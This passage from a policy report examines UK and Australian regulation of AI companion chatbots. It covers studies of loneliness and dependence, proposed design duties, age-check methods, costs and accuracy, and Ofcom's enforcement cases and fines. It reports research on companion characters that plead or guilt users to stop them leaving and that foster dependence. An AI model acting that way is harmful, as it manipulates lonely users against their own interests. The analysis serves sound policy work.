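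The trial found that people who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more human. Those people reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. But the main measure of impact didn't distinguish good effects from bad ones, so a participant who said Replika had helped their marriage could score as highly as one who said it had damaged theirs.

Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). That result counts against describing companions as inherently addictive. But it is weak evidence about the people lawmakers worry about most, because the trial included no children and its participants were paid and had not sought out a companion. A trial of this size could also miss a small effect, or a large effect on a few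 people.

A bigger experiment gives more reason for concern. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025), 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks, or about 11 per person per day. The study randomised whether people typed or spoke and what they talked about. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

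But the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so people may have talked to the chatbot more because they were already lonely. The researchers did assign topics, and personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence compared with open-ended ones. Impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence among heavy users. A rule aimed only at intimate talk could therefore miss some dependence.

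The same doubt about cause and effect applies to *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which found that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with other people. But De Freitas and colleagues report that their earlier research found companions can relieve loneliness, largely because users feel heard. In one data set from that work, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, which is long enough to show comfort but not the effects after a year.

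Critics such as Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that these products exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into something to sell. That objection would stand even if users felt better, since a comforting product can still be overpriced or dishonest. The studies give lawmakers fairly strong support for a rule against manipulative goodbyes, but not yet for a limit on how long an adult may talk to a companion each day.

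*Artificial Intimacy*, an Ofcom discussion paper, explores how people in the UK use companion chatbots and what this could mean for online safety. Ofcom research published the same day found that 35% of children who use chatbots do so daily, according to Telecompaper. Most of that use is probably not for companionship. The discussion paper places no duty on providers, and Ofcom says any change to its powers is a matter for government and Parliament.

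### Duties on design

Lawmakers could regulate how a companion works as well as what it writes. Sir Jeremy Wright, who was culture secretary when the government produced its first plans for the Act, told the Communications and Digital Committee that a list of dos and don'ts goes out of date almost immediately. He prefers a duty of care, which makes a company responsible for preventing foreseeable harm and leaves it to work out how. Lorna Woods, an emeritus professor of internet law who helped develop the idea, added that companies control the design of their services, so it is fair to hold them responsible for that design's effects.

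The Act already contains some of this thinking, since one aim of its duties is to make services "safe by design", as Ofcom's *Annex 2 Legal framework* explains. But Woods told the committee that Ofcom's codes concentrate on things the Act specifically mentions, such as takedown systems and age checks. If that is right, a general aim will not be enough to make Ofcom write rules about clingy characters.

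A small company can't easily tell when it has done enough. Australia's digital duty of care, as the government proposed it, would require services to provide a safe environment "so far as is reasonably practicable" and to ensure the safety of features such as AI systems, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Digital Duty of Care*. Tansy's founder might reasonably wonder whether a character may say "I missed you", or whether four hours of chat a day is too much. A large company can pay lawyers to make a defensible guess, but Tansy might ignore the duty or make its characters so bland that users move to a less careful competitor.

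Smith sees this as a matter of principle as well as cost, because people subject to a law should be able to predict with reasonable certainty what it requires. The Act requires the measures in Ofcom's codes to be clear and detailed enough for providers to understand what they involve in practice. When the Children's Commissioner for England complained that the children's code read like a technical document for companies, Smith replied that the purpose of a code is to tell companies how to comply.

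The two sides are closer than they seem, because the statute can set a broad duty and a code can set precise measures. For example, a code could say that after a clear goodbye a character may reply once, but may not plead, make the user feel guilty or hint at a secret to keep the user talking. It could also require a truthful answer when a user steps outside the story and sincerely asks whether the character is human. Tansy could turn both rules into instructions for its model and test them within a few days. It is harder to write a rule about dependence, since no study has established a safe amount of use. Requiring providers to offer breaks and keep track of very heavy use would be more honest than inventing a limit.

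Regulators could start from a recommended practice that the engineering body IEEE published in June 2026 on AI systems that imitate empathy to build a relationship with the user. The chair of the group that wrote it recommends it to regulators in Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality*, but is not a neutral judge of it. Still, it gives a small company something to follow while lawmakers debate, provided somebody turns it into a short checklist.

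### Reading intimate conversations

Many of these measures involve looking at what users tell their companions. Muldoon and Mullally report that half of young people in the UK are comfortable discussing their mental health with a confidential AI companion, and that one in ten has had intimate or sexual interactions with one. A user who learns that the conversation isn't confidential, because staff may read it, might say less, including about suicide.

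The Act requires providers to have particular regard to privacy and freedom of expression when they choose safety measures. Smith points out that the steps a platform takes to meet its duties under the Act affect its users' right to free expression. A chatbot has no such right, but the user who writes half the conversation does, and adults may have good reasons to want dark fiction or a frank discussion of death.

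FIPR (2026), a technology policy body, told Ofcom in February that nobody has established how well automated tools and upload filters prevent harm. It recommended regulating for outcomes and warned against restricting encryption and anonymity. Its doubts are about online services in general. A filter on a companion chatbot's own replies seems easier to defend than most, because the software can block a dangerous reply without a person reading it or the company keeping a record. Scanning the user's messages is more intrusive, and passing them to staff or the police is the most intrusive of the three.

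Monitoring for dependence could be the most intrusive kind. Software may need only the last few lines of a chat to detect a dangerous message, but it would have to track a user's moods and relationships for months to detect a gradual withdrawal from friends. A company of seven people would then hold a psychological profile of every customer, which hackers could steal or a buyer could acquire if the business failed.

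Design rules can avoid much of this because a regulator can check compliance without reading real conversations. De Freitas and colleagues used a simulated user to measure manipulative replies to goodbyes on six commercial apps, and Ofcom could test Tansy's characters in the same way.

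## Age checks on intimate services

Rules about what a character may say to a child only help if the provider knows which users are children. A 13-year-old can get past Tansy's tick box as easily as anyone. More reliable checks cost money and still let some children through. They can also require adults to prove their age, and sometimes their identity, before having a conversation they would not want linked to their name.

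### When the law requires a check

The UK requires highly effective age assurance for apps that make explicit images. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) explains that the requirement also covers any user-to-user service that allows pornography or material encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A user-to-user provider that bans all this material, and can remove it, generally does not need to check ages under this requirement. The Online Safety Act does not require any service to set a minimum age.

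A provider can also avoid the image rule by making sure its generator cannot produce pornography. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025) suggests blocking certain words in requests, screening pictures before users see them, removing pornography from the training data, and having testers try to defeat these safeguards.

Australia offers a similar choice but covers more content. Since 9 March 2026, a companion chatbot that can produce sexually explicit, self-harm or high-impact violent material must either stop producing it or check that the user is an adult. Written pornography counts, according to eSafety's *Frequently asked questions about access to online porn and other adult content*, so a text-only erotic companion needs a check in Australia but not in the UK. The provider can check users when they log in or wait until they ask for restricted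 material.

Later deadlines applied to search engines, which had until 27 June 2026 to introduce age checks for logged-in users, and to app stores, which had until 9 September to introduce them for downloads of apps rated R18+, Australia's adults-only rating. In its April fact sheet, *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026), the regulator eSafety named AI chatbots among its first priorities for the year and said it would look for systemic failures rather than punish a company each time a child got past its age checks.

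Some companies would rather remove explicit content than check users' ages. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, told eSafety that its free Australian services would offer only "safe for work" material, according to Biometric Update's *Australia expands age checks to AI chatbots, app stores, porn sites*. A small companion provider could do the same, although keeping a chatbot from writing explicit material is harder than taking down a video.

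### What each method takes in and gives out

| Method | What the user supplies | What the companion provider needs to receive | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | A photo of an identity document and a picture of their face | Confirmation that the user is over 18 | Fake or borrowed documents; some adults have none |
| Facial age estimation | A picture of their face | An estimated age, or a yes or no | Errors close to 18; a photo of an adult held up to the camera |
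| Bank records | Permission to consult their bank | A yes or no | A borrowed login; some adults have no suitable account |
| Credit card | Card details | The bank's approval of the card | A parent's card; many adults have only debit cards |
| Mobile phone records | A phone number | Whether the network has removed its adult-content filter | A parent may have removed the filter from a child's phone |
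| Email history | An email address | An estimated age | A parent's address; a young adult's short history |
| Digital identity | Approval through an app that stores verified details | A yes or no | A weak original check; a borrowed phone |
| Inference from behaviour | Their normal activity on the service | An estimated age | Misleading behaviour, including role play |
| App store or device signal | An age that the store or device already holds | An age range, or a yes or no | Shared devices; no signal when the user opens a website |

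Ofcom considers the first seven methods capable of being highly effective. A debit card is not enough, because children can have one. A provider can rely on an age check done by an app store or device, but it remains responsible for ensuring that the check was highly effective and that the result was passed on reliably.

Ofcom left inferring age from users' behaviour off its list of suitable methods, and says that it has "serious doubts" about some of these systems. Adults may role-play as schoolchildren in companion chats, so mentions of homework, a teacher or being sent to bed could be misleading, even though these chats might seem to offer better clues to age than social media does. The method also means searching adults' conversations.

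Australia accepts a wider range of methods. eSafety lists checks of documents, faces and credit cards, as well as confirmation by a parent and AI estimates based on other relevant data. It also says a service should offer more than one method and never make government-issued identification the only option.

### Ofcom's four criteria

Choosing a method from Ofcom's list is not enough to comply, because a provider can use a good method badly. The whole process has to meet four criteria:

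- **Technical accuracy:** it gives the right answer in laboratory tests.
- **Robustness:** it still works with poor lighting, cheap cameras and children who try to cheat.
- **Reliability:** it gives consistent results and uses trustworthy evidence.
- **Fairness:** it does not make many more mistakes about some groups of people than others.

Ofcom explains what to measure but does not set a minimum score, so a small provider has some freedom but cannot be certain in advance that its check is good enough.

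A cheap age-check system is most likely to fail on robustness. According to Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*, Ofcom found that children could too easily get round the pornography company AVS's check, which relied on an uploaded photo. Liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, makes a photo check harder to get round. If a check uses a card, phone number or email address, the provider can send a one-time code to test whether the user controls it.

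Tansy could buy an age check from a specialist company instead of building one, and could rely on that company's tests if it understood what they measured. If Tansy made explicit images, it would also have to publish a summary of its written record of the check. Using a certified supplier would help Tansy make its case to Ofcom but would not guarantee compliance.

A small company may have more trouble with an age check's settings than with its technology. *Part D* of the Age Assurance Technology Trial, a study for the Australian government, found that some services did not know how to set the cut-off age for their own needs, and that suppliers often gave them too little guidance on when to ask for a second check.

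### How accurate is a face estimate?

Facial age estimation uses a model trained on pictures of people whose ages are known, and it does not need to identify the person. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, puts the average error of the best systems at about 2.5 years around the ages of 16 to 18. A system with an error that large cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

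When suppliers' systems in the Australian trial had to decide, without a safety margin, whether people were at least 16, they wrongly passed 73% of 15-year-olds and 38% of 13-year-olds. These figures exclude two suppliers with consistently poor results.

Services use a "challenge age" above the legal limit. If the limit is 18 and the challenge age is 25, anyone the software estimates to be under 25 must prove their age in another way. In the Australian trial, the risk of wrongly passing a child at an 18+ gate was close to zero once the estimated age reached 21 or 22. POST says services commonly choose 25.

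The choice of supplier matters too. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes how NIST, the US standards agency, tested age-estimation algorithms on about eleven million official photographs. In an August 2025 update to the results, one algorithm's estimates for people aged 18 to 24 were wrong by an average of 2.8 years on police mugshots and 10.5 years on visa photographs. Accuracy also varied with sex and region of birth, and no algorithm was best for everyone.

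The false positive rate, which here means the share of children whom the software judges to be above the challenge age, is more useful to a provider than the average error. The average error treats a guess that is too low the same as one that is too high, so a provider cannot use it to work out how many children will get in. An algorithm from the company Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate in NIST's May 2026 results for a challenge age of 25, at 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

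Another supplier, Yoti, reports that its system wrongly estimates six in every 1,000 children aged 13 to 17 to be over 21, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti confirms compliance for MyFace liveness tool with iBeta PAD retests*. That error rate is lower than Dermalog's, despite a smaller safety margin. But Yoti tested its own product, and the two tests may have used very different photographs, so NIST's figure is safer for planning.

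### A worked example

Suppose a companion app offers explicit chat and pictures and has 200,000 monthly users. Children make up 10% of users, all aged 14 to 17, the age group in NIST's challenge-age test. Of the 180,000 adults, 40% are under 25. The company introduces an 18+ age check that estimates each user's age from their face. Anyone who appears younger than the challenge age of 25 must then pass a document or credit card check.

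The example uses NIST's 1.7% for the children. For the adults, it assumes that the software sends on 90% of those aged 18 to 24 and 15% of those aged 25 or over. The 90% figure is plausible because such software estimates that nearly all of the youngest adults are under 25. In a UK certification test, Yoti's software put 99.3% of 18-year-olds below that age, according to Biometric Update's *New ACCS evaluation of Yoti age estimation shows further accuracy gain*, and the share should fall as people approach 25.

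| Group | Users | Pass on the face estimate | Need a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 14 to 17 | 20,000 | 340 | 19,660 |
| Adults aged 18 to 24 | 72,000 | 7,200 | 64,800 |
| Adults aged 25 or over | 108,000 | 91,800 | 16,200 |
| Total | 200,000 | 99,340 | 100,660 |

Given the uncertainty in NIST's figure, the face estimate would admit between 140 and 540 children. A supplier with a 5% error rate would admit 1,000. NIST did not test attempts to fool the camera with make-up or a disguise, so the number could be higher in practice.

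More children might get in through the second check. If 5% of the children sent to it passed with a parent's card or an older friend's help, another 983 would get in, nearly three times as many as the face estimate let through by mistake. The two checks together would still keep out about 93% of the children, far more than a tick box would.

It would also inconvenience 81,000 adults, or 45% of adult users, by requiring a second check. If a fifth of them gave up, the company would lose 16,200 adult users, about 8% of its whole audience. A challenge age of 21 would spare many people in their early twenties that check but would probably let in more children.

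The total cost depends mainly on the price of the second check. The prices below are assumptions that show a range, not supplier quotes. The last column uses an assumed annual revenue of $300,000, based on $1.50 per monthly user, which is roughly Character.AI's figure for 2025.

| Price of a face estimate and a second check | Face estimates | Second checks | Total | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
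| 5 cents and 25 cents | $10,000 | $25,165 | $35,165 | 12% |
| 10 cents and 50 cents | $20,000 | $50,330 | $70,330 | 23% |
| 20 cents and $1 | $40,000 | $100,660 | $140,660 | 47% |

This is only the cost of checking the existing users once. If 20,000 new people try the app each month, checking them will add about $7,000 a month at the middle prices, and many of them may leave after one conversation.

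Ofcom found that the direct costs of age checks were "not prohibitively high" and in line with its earlier estimates. Its evidence came from pornography, social media and dating services. The middle bill in the example is 35 cents per user, which is very little compared with a $9.99 monthly subscription. A company with a large free audience would find it much harder to afford, because its average user brings in so little. Ofcom also found that many pornography sites lost traffic after introducing checks, which reduced revenue for those that depended on advertising.

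To spend less on age checks, a small provider could check only people who ask for explicit material, or accept as proof of age the credit card a subscriber already pays with. It could also stop offering explicit material, which might drive away some customers but would remove the legal reason for many of the checks.

### Getting round the checks

Age checks became much more common in the UK after the duties to protect children took effect on 25 July 2025. Ofcom counted more than 69 million completed checks on 32 services in the second half of that year, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* reports that visits to popular pornography sites fell sharply, while the use of VPNs, which can hide a user's country, surged.

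PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* summarises Ofcom data from May 2026 showing that 25% of children aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the previous six months. People also use VPNs for privacy or to watch foreign television, so this figure does not show how many children were avoiding age checks. Only 5% of children said they had bypassed an age check, although 16% thought they could.

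The 5% figure probably understates the problem. Ofcom acknowledges that children may not admit to breaking rules. Many of those surveyed may also never have wanted to get past a check. Biometric Update's *Social media companies have failed to enforce their minimum age requirements* reports that 8% of online children try to reach pornography. Among determined children, the share who succeed could therefore be much higher.

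A child can also go to a service that doesn't check ages. Ofcom found that almost half of the pornography services children visited had no age checks, and that some sites without them had become more popular. Companion apps could easily follow the same pattern. A small provider that pays for a good check may lose users to a competitor that ignores the law, and those users may end up with a companion that has weaker safeguards. Someone who has become attached to one character over several months may be less willing to switch than a new user.

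Borrowed accounts are harder to measure. An adult might share a password for a film service but would probably hesitate to lend a child an account full of private conversations. It seems more likely that an older brother or friend would pass the check once on the child's own account. Repeating the check can catch this, but each repeat costs money and annoys adults. A provider could limit repeat checks to accounts that show signs that the user has changed, such as a new device.

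Ofcom wants providers to guard against tricks that children can easily use, and treats recommending a VPN to get round an age check as an example of non-compliance. eSafety goes further and expects providers to detect VPNs, for instance by recognising internet addresses that VPN companies use or noticing when a user's location changes suspiciously. A seven-person company could buy a detection service, but that might also block adults who use a VPN for good reasons. The company could avoid the problem by checking every user worldwide, but that would cost much more.

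### Privacy

An age check on a companion app can link a person's legal identity to their sexual fantasies, loneliness or thoughts of suicide. Anyone who steals that record has material for blackmail. For an adult hiding their sexuality from their family, being identified as a user of a particular app could be harmful even if nobody reads the conversations.

A companion provider doesn't need a user's name or date of birth to confirm that they are an adult. A bank, for example, can use its records to confirm that someone is over 18 and share nothing else with the provider. A separate age-check company can do the same with a passport. It examines the document, sends back a yes or no and deletes the image, so neither company holds both the passport and the chats.

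Facial estimation can reveal even less. The Australian trial examined a system from Privately that runs entirely on the user's phone and never sends the image anywhere. It usually took less than five seconds, even on cheap Android phones. POST notes that facial estimation generally doesn't fall under the UK's strictest rules for biometric data, because it doesn't identify anyone. But the many young adults who look under 25 will still have to use another method, which may be less private.

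Reusable age tokens could reduce how often people have to show a document. A token is a digital record that someone has passed an age check, which they can present to other services. A badly designed token could let the company that issued it see every adult service where the person uses it. A better one would prove the person's age without sending information back to the issuer.

These designs work only if companies delete what they promise to delete. Biometric Update's *Private, effective age verification is possible* reports that, according to the Australian trial's preliminary findings, some suppliers were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace a person's age checks. Such tools require suppliers to collect and keep records, which the findings described as unnecessary and disproportionate. A companion provider should ask a supplier what it keeps and for how long,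 and write the answer into the contract.

Age checks add more privacy risk for some users than for others. A subscriber who pays with a card in their own name has already given the company a way to identify them. Someone who uses a free companion under a false name, perhaps to discuss something they have never told anyone, loses the most privacy. They may stop using the service if it asks for a passport, even though the law allows adults to use it.

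### A gate, a separate version or a check by the app store

An 18+ gate for the whole app is the simplest policy to explain. It keeps most children away from manipulative characters and the risk of dependence, as well as explicit material. But it requires every adult to go through an age check, even those who only want to talk about their day, and it gives a determined 16-year-old a strong reason to cheat. It also does nothing for vulnerable adults, so the provider would still need crisis referrals and safe replies.

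A separate version for minors makes age-check mistakes less serious. The provider could put everyone in a restricted version by default and check age only when somebody asked for adult features. An adult whom the software wrongly judged to be 17 could keep using the restricted version while finding another way to prove their age. In the worked example, if 30% of each group asked for adult features, the middle bill for age checks would fall from about $70,000 to $21,000, or 7% of revenue.

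The restricted version has to be suitable for children, and filtering out sexual content is not enough, because a polite character can still make a lonely 13-year-old feel guilty about logging off. The provider may also want different rules for 13- and 17-year-olds, but face-based age estimates cannot reliably tell them apart. Character.AI, which has far more safety staff than Nomi or Chai, ended open-ended chat for under-18s in Australia rather than keep offering them a milder version. A company of seven people might reasonably decide it cannot run a good children's service.

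Age checks by an app store or device would relieve small companies of most of the work. A user could prove their age once, and the store could then block adult apps or tell each app that the user is an adult. In Australia, stores such as Apple's and Google's must now take appropriate steps to stop under-18s from downloading apps rated R18+ and to ensure that apps are suitably rated. A store that already knows someone's age may not need to ask again. In the worked example, if four-fifths of the users in each group arrived with a reliable age signal from their store, the company would need to check only the rest, at a cost of about $14,000.

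A rule requiring age checks at download covers only apps whose rating triggers the check. If a companion app is rated for younger users but produces explicit material after a few messages, the store will never check the user's age. A child may also use an app already installed on a parent's tablet.

Websites are a bigger gap, because anyone can use a browser-based companion without visiting an app store. A provider rejected by a store or unhappy with its rules can continue on the web. A check built into the phone or browser could cover both routes, but websites would have to request the age signal and act on it. The approach would also give a few very large companies more information about adults and more control over which services they can use. Ofcom plans to consider protections at the app-store level in a report due by January 2027.

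The most practical approach for a small provider is probably to accept a reliable age signal from an app store or device where one exists, and run its own check on everyone else. If its basic version can be made safe enough for teenagers, it can require that check only for adult features. Otherwise, it should require the check before users can enter the service, and accept that some adults will leave.

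## Investigations, fines and the regulator's capacity

If a provider ignores its duties, Ofcom can investigate it, order it to change and fine it. So far Ofcom has mostly used these powers against pornography sites. Those cases show how Ofcom might treat a small companion provider, because the procedure is the same and at least one of the sites seems to have fewer staff than Nomi.

### From the first letter to the fine

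Fapello, a pornography site, had roughly 650,000 to 850,000 monthly UK users in late 2025. The person who answers its email told Ofcom that it was a "small-scale, private project" with no company behind it, run by a single webmaster outside the UK. Ofcom's *Confirmation Decision* (2026) on the site gives a date for almost every step of the case.

Ofcom first wrote to the site on 24 April 2025, three months before the duty to check ages took effect. It had written three more times by 4 November without getting a proper answer. On 12 and 13 November, its staff went through the site, took screenshots and found no age check. Ofcom opened an investigation on 19 November. Two days later the webmaster asked which age-check service to use, and the checks went live on 27 November.

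Ofcom also wanted to know who ran the site and how much it earned. Section 100 of the Online Safety Act lets it demand such information during an investigation or while deciding whether to open one. Ofcom sent a draft demand on the day it opened the investigation and the binding version on 12 December. After Ofcom issued a warning and extended the deadline to 14 January, the webmaster refused to give a name, called the site's revenue "incidental" and argued that a private individual abroad did not have to answer. By then the site had blocked UK visitors. In February Ofcom added the failure to answer to the case as a separate breach.

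On 12 May 2026 Ofcom issued a provisional decision with its findings and proposed penalties. The provider had until 10 June to submit its arguments, formally called "representations", but sent none. On 8 July Ofcom issued its final decision, which the Act calls a confirmation decision. Under section 132, such a decision can require changes, impose a penalty, do both or do neither.

Ofcom fined the webmaster £600,000 for going four months without age checks and £30,000 for not answering its questions. It added £200 a day until the webmaster gave a name, for up to 60 days. A provider can appeal to the Upper Tribunal, which reviews whether Ofcom acted lawfully and can quash the decision, but does not decide the case afresh.

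### The Novi case

Novi's companion site, Joi.com, had nearly 6.5 million monthly users in late 2025, of whom 100,000 to 300,000 (less than 5%) were in the UK. Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi on 15 January 2026. Its *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) gives two concerns: that Novi might not have used highly effective age checks to keep children from pornography, as section 12 of the Act requires, and that it might not have carried out and recorded a children's access assessment, as section 36 requires.

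If a provider missed the 16 April 2025 deadline for its first access assessment, the Act treats its service as likely to attract children until the provider completes one. Novi therefore could not have avoided the duty to check ages by skipping the assessment.

Both sections Ofcom chose are in Part 3 of the Act, so it evidently classed Joi.com as a user-to-user service. It did not rely on the Part 5 rules on explicit images that a provider's own software makes.

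Ofcom did not say which feature of Joi.com it had in mind. Its choice could equally rest on its view that anything a user-made character produces is user-generated content, which Rei-Anderson disputes, or on users being able to publish explicit pictures for one another. A decision might have settled the question, but Ofcom closed the case on 31 July 2026 without findings. According to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a law firm's running log of the Act, Novi had introduced age checks, and Ofcom concluded that enforcement was no longer "an administrative priority".

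Ofcom has ended several other cases in this way. Its *Investigation into Duplanto Ltd’s compliance* uses almost the same words about a provider that had blocked UK users shortly after the duty took effect. *Investigation into whether Score Internet Group LLC has failed to comply* reports that Ofcom dropped the case once the company had taken steps to introduce age checks. In *Investigation into Trendio Ltd’s compliance*, the provider showed that it had tried in good faith to meet the deadline.

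The result in Novi's case was probably good for children in the UK. The site now has age checks, and adults can presumably still use it. But Ofcom made no finding on whether Novi had complied with its duties, and it investigated only two of them. If Joi.com is a user-to-user service, Novi must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, but the investigation did not cover what the site's characters say about suicide, for example, and it did little for adult users beyond adding an age check.

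Fapello's webmaster also introduced age checks soon after Ofcom opened its investigation, but was still fined £600,000. Plausible reasons for the difference are that Fapello had at least twice as many UK users as Joi.com, had ignored months of letters and would not say who ran it. But Ofcom has not explained why it punished one provider's past conduct and not the other's, so a small company can't easily predict which treatment it would get.

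### Four fines against small sites

Of the four providers that Ofcom fined, Itai Tech, the company behind the AI "nudification" site Undress.cc, is probably the closest match for a companion app that makes explicit images. The other three ran ordinary pornography sites. The table below adds Novi for comparison. The dates come mainly from the Ofcom case pages *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (2025), *Investigation into whether First Time Videos LLC has failed to comply* (2025) and *Investigation into the provider of Xgroovy* (2025), and from the Fapello decision.

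| Provider | Opened | Final decision | Days taken | Total fine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itai Tech | 9 May 2025 | 20 November 2025 | 195 | £55,000 | Paid; blocked UK users |
| First Time Videos | 10 June 2025 | 18 June 2026 | 373 | £80,000 | Paid; blocked UK users |
| Xgroovy | 10 September 2025 | 3 September 2026 | 358 | £730,000 | Added age checks, then blocked UK users |
| Fapello | 19 November 2025 | 8 July 2026 | 231 | £630,000 | Added age checks, then blocked UK users |
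| Novi | 15 January 2026 | None; closed 31 July 2026 | 197 | None | Added age checks |

The totals exclude daily penalties. They include separate fines for not answering Ofcom's demands for information on time, which were £5,000 for Itai Tech and £30,000 each for Xgroovy and Fapello.

All four fined providers ended up blocking UK users. When a pornography site does this, it is a reasonably good outcome for children and a small loss for adults, who have plenty of alternatives. A companion app that did the same would also cut adults off from a character they might have talked to every night for a year. Novi is the only provider in the table that seems to have stayed in the UK with age checks.

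How long a case took often had little to do with how soon children got any protection. Fapello's age checks went live eight days after the investigation opened, and the remaining seven months mostly concerned the penalty and the webmaster's identity. First Time Videos was much slower, ignoring Ofcom from January 2025 until its lawyer replied a year later. In the meantime, it put its videos behind a paywall that accepted PayPal and debit cards, which children can use. Ofcom's *Confirmation Decision* (2026) on the company found that it was still breaking the law 17 months after the duty began.

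That decision gave First Time Videos 72 hours to install a proper check. Ofcom said the market offered many suitable products that a company could install in that time. That seems fair for the installation itself, since Fapello's lone webmaster managed it in about a week. A small provider may find it harder to pay for the checks and choose a sensible challenge age.

### Where the time goes

In all four decided cases, Ofcom spent between two-thirds and four-fifths of each case reaching a provisional decision. Providers then had 20 working days to respond. Removing the right to reply would therefore save only about a month in a case that lasts a year.

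Finding the provider and getting it to answer can take much longer. Ofcom sent Xgroovy a demand for information in September 2025 and extended the investigation in November because Xgroovy had not replied. After some correspondence, Ofcom set that part of the case aside. In March 2026 it sent the demand again, to new contact details that Xgroovy had supplied, and again received no answer.

These cases were also easy to prove, because two members of staff can check in an afternoon whether a website asks for proof of age. A case about what a companion chatbot says would need far more work. Ofcom might have to hold hundreds of test conversations, some lasting weeks, and show that a dangerous reply was a predictable failure, not an isolated accident. The provider could change its system prompt overnight, after which nobody could reproduce the reply. It could also dispute whether the message was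 illegal and whether the Act covered the conversation.

A case about a missing risk assessment would be easier because Ofcom could ask for the document, but judging its quality also takes time. Reed Smith describes how Im.ge, an image-sharing service, sent Ofcom a risk assessment after receiving a provisional decision in February 2026. Ofcom had to withdraw that decision and in July issued a new one, which provisionally found the assessment inadequate. A small provider that submits a poor document late can therefore delay a case by several months, even unintentionally.

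### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine depends on the provider's "qualifying worldwide revenue". If R stands for that revenue, the cap is:

maximum fine = the greater of £18 million and 0.10 × R

The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying revenue, whichever is greater. For a companion company with £2 million of qualifying revenue, 10% is £200,000, so the maximum is £18 million, or nine years' revenue. The percentage raises the maximum only when a company's qualifying revenue exceeds £180 million a year, so every small provider faces the same £18 million cap.

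Qualifying revenue includes only money connected with the regulated part of a service. On a user-to-user service, that is the part where people may encounter user-generated content. A companion provider might therefore argue that subscriptions to private chats with its own characters do not count. Winning that argument would not lower the maximum fine for a small company, but it might help persuade Ofcom to impose a smaller fine.

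No small company is likely to face £18 million in practice, because the Act requires a fine to be appropriate and proportionate. For a firm earning £2 million, fines equal to those in the table would have these effects:

| Same fine as | Amount | Share of £2 million revenue | Share of the £18 million maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itai Tech | £55,000 | 2.75% | 0.3% |
| First Time Videos | £80,000 | 4% | 0.4% |
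| Fapello | £630,000 | 31.5% | 3.5% |
| Xgroovy | £730,000 | 36.5% | 4.1% |

A company could probably survive either of the smaller amounts, but the larger ones would take around four months' revenue and could easily close a firm that makes little profit.

Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA* finds from Ofcom's first decisions that deterrence is the regulator's main aim. Ofcom also weighs the harm, how long the breach lasted, whether the provider knew about it, and the provider's finances and cooperation. Itai Tech's fine was low partly because it blocked UK users soon after the investigation opened. Smaller services can still pay proportionally more. Ofcom gave Im.ge and 4chan the same fixed penalty of £20,000, although Im.ge had an estimated 855 monthly UK users and 4chan had hundreds of thousands. Ofcom gave more weight to the sexual abuse material that child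 protection organisations had found on Im.ge than to the service's small audience.

Ofcom had revenue figures for First Time Videos, which it judged to have "significant financial size and strength", and fined it £80,000. It had no such figures for Fapello, but noted that the site carried advertising and had many UK users, and so might be financially strong. Fapello's webmaster may earn very little, but gave up the best argument for a lower fine by refusing to provide accounts. A company that really is small would benefit from sending its accounts early.

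### Does it pay to wait?

Ofcom wants fines to be large enough that breaking the law costs more than complying. Its lower fines may be too small for that. In the earlier example of an app with 200,000 users, one round of age checks cost about $70,000 at mid-range prices, or roughly £53,000 at the exchange rate Ofcom used for First Time Videos. That is almost the same as Itai Tech's total fine, and Itai Tech had also saved the cost of the checks and kept its UK customers until it blocked them.

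Providers have even more incentive to wait because most that break the rules may never hear from Ofcom. If one in ten eventually paid an £80,000 fine, the average fine across all of them would be £8,000. Nobody knows the real chance of a fine, and a provider would also have to consider legal costs and bad publicity. Still, Novi's case suggests that a company can sometimes wait for an investigation, add age checks and pay no fine.

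However, the fines for Fapello and Xgroovy, which came after Itai Tech's, show that late compliance does not always save a provider from a penalty. A cautious founder might well decide that age checks are cheaper than risking a fine from Ofcom. The threat of a fine works best on companies that plan to stay in business under the same name. Itai Tech had applied to be removed from the UK company register around the time it was fined, according to BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks*, although it later paid. Companies abroad that refuse to pay are harder to deal with, and Ofcom may need help from courts or other businesses.

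### 450 people and 100,000 services

Ofcom has hired about 450 people for online safety, and Katten cites an estimate that 100,000 services fall within the Act's scope. That is more than 200 services for each member of staff. Spending just one working day a year on each service would take about 455 people working 220 days each, which would leave nobody to write codes, carry out research or pursue a case.

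The number of services could be higher. Ofcom's decision on Fapello refers to "many hundreds of thousands" of adult services that the Act might cover. These estimates are rough, and many of the services are probably tiny or abandoned. But Ofcom could closely examine only a small share of them under any plausible estimate.

Ofcom therefore has to choose which cases to pursue. It organises much of its work into enforcement programmes, each dealing with one problem across many services. The programme on age checks began in January 2025 with sites that publish their own pornography, and expanded in July 2025 to sites where users upload it. Within a programme, Ofcom favours cases that could affect many people or cause serious harm. It said it prioritised investigating Fapello and four other providers because of the risk their services posed. Ofcom (2026) gave user numbers as the reason for choosing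 Bit Hive, which runs another pornography site.

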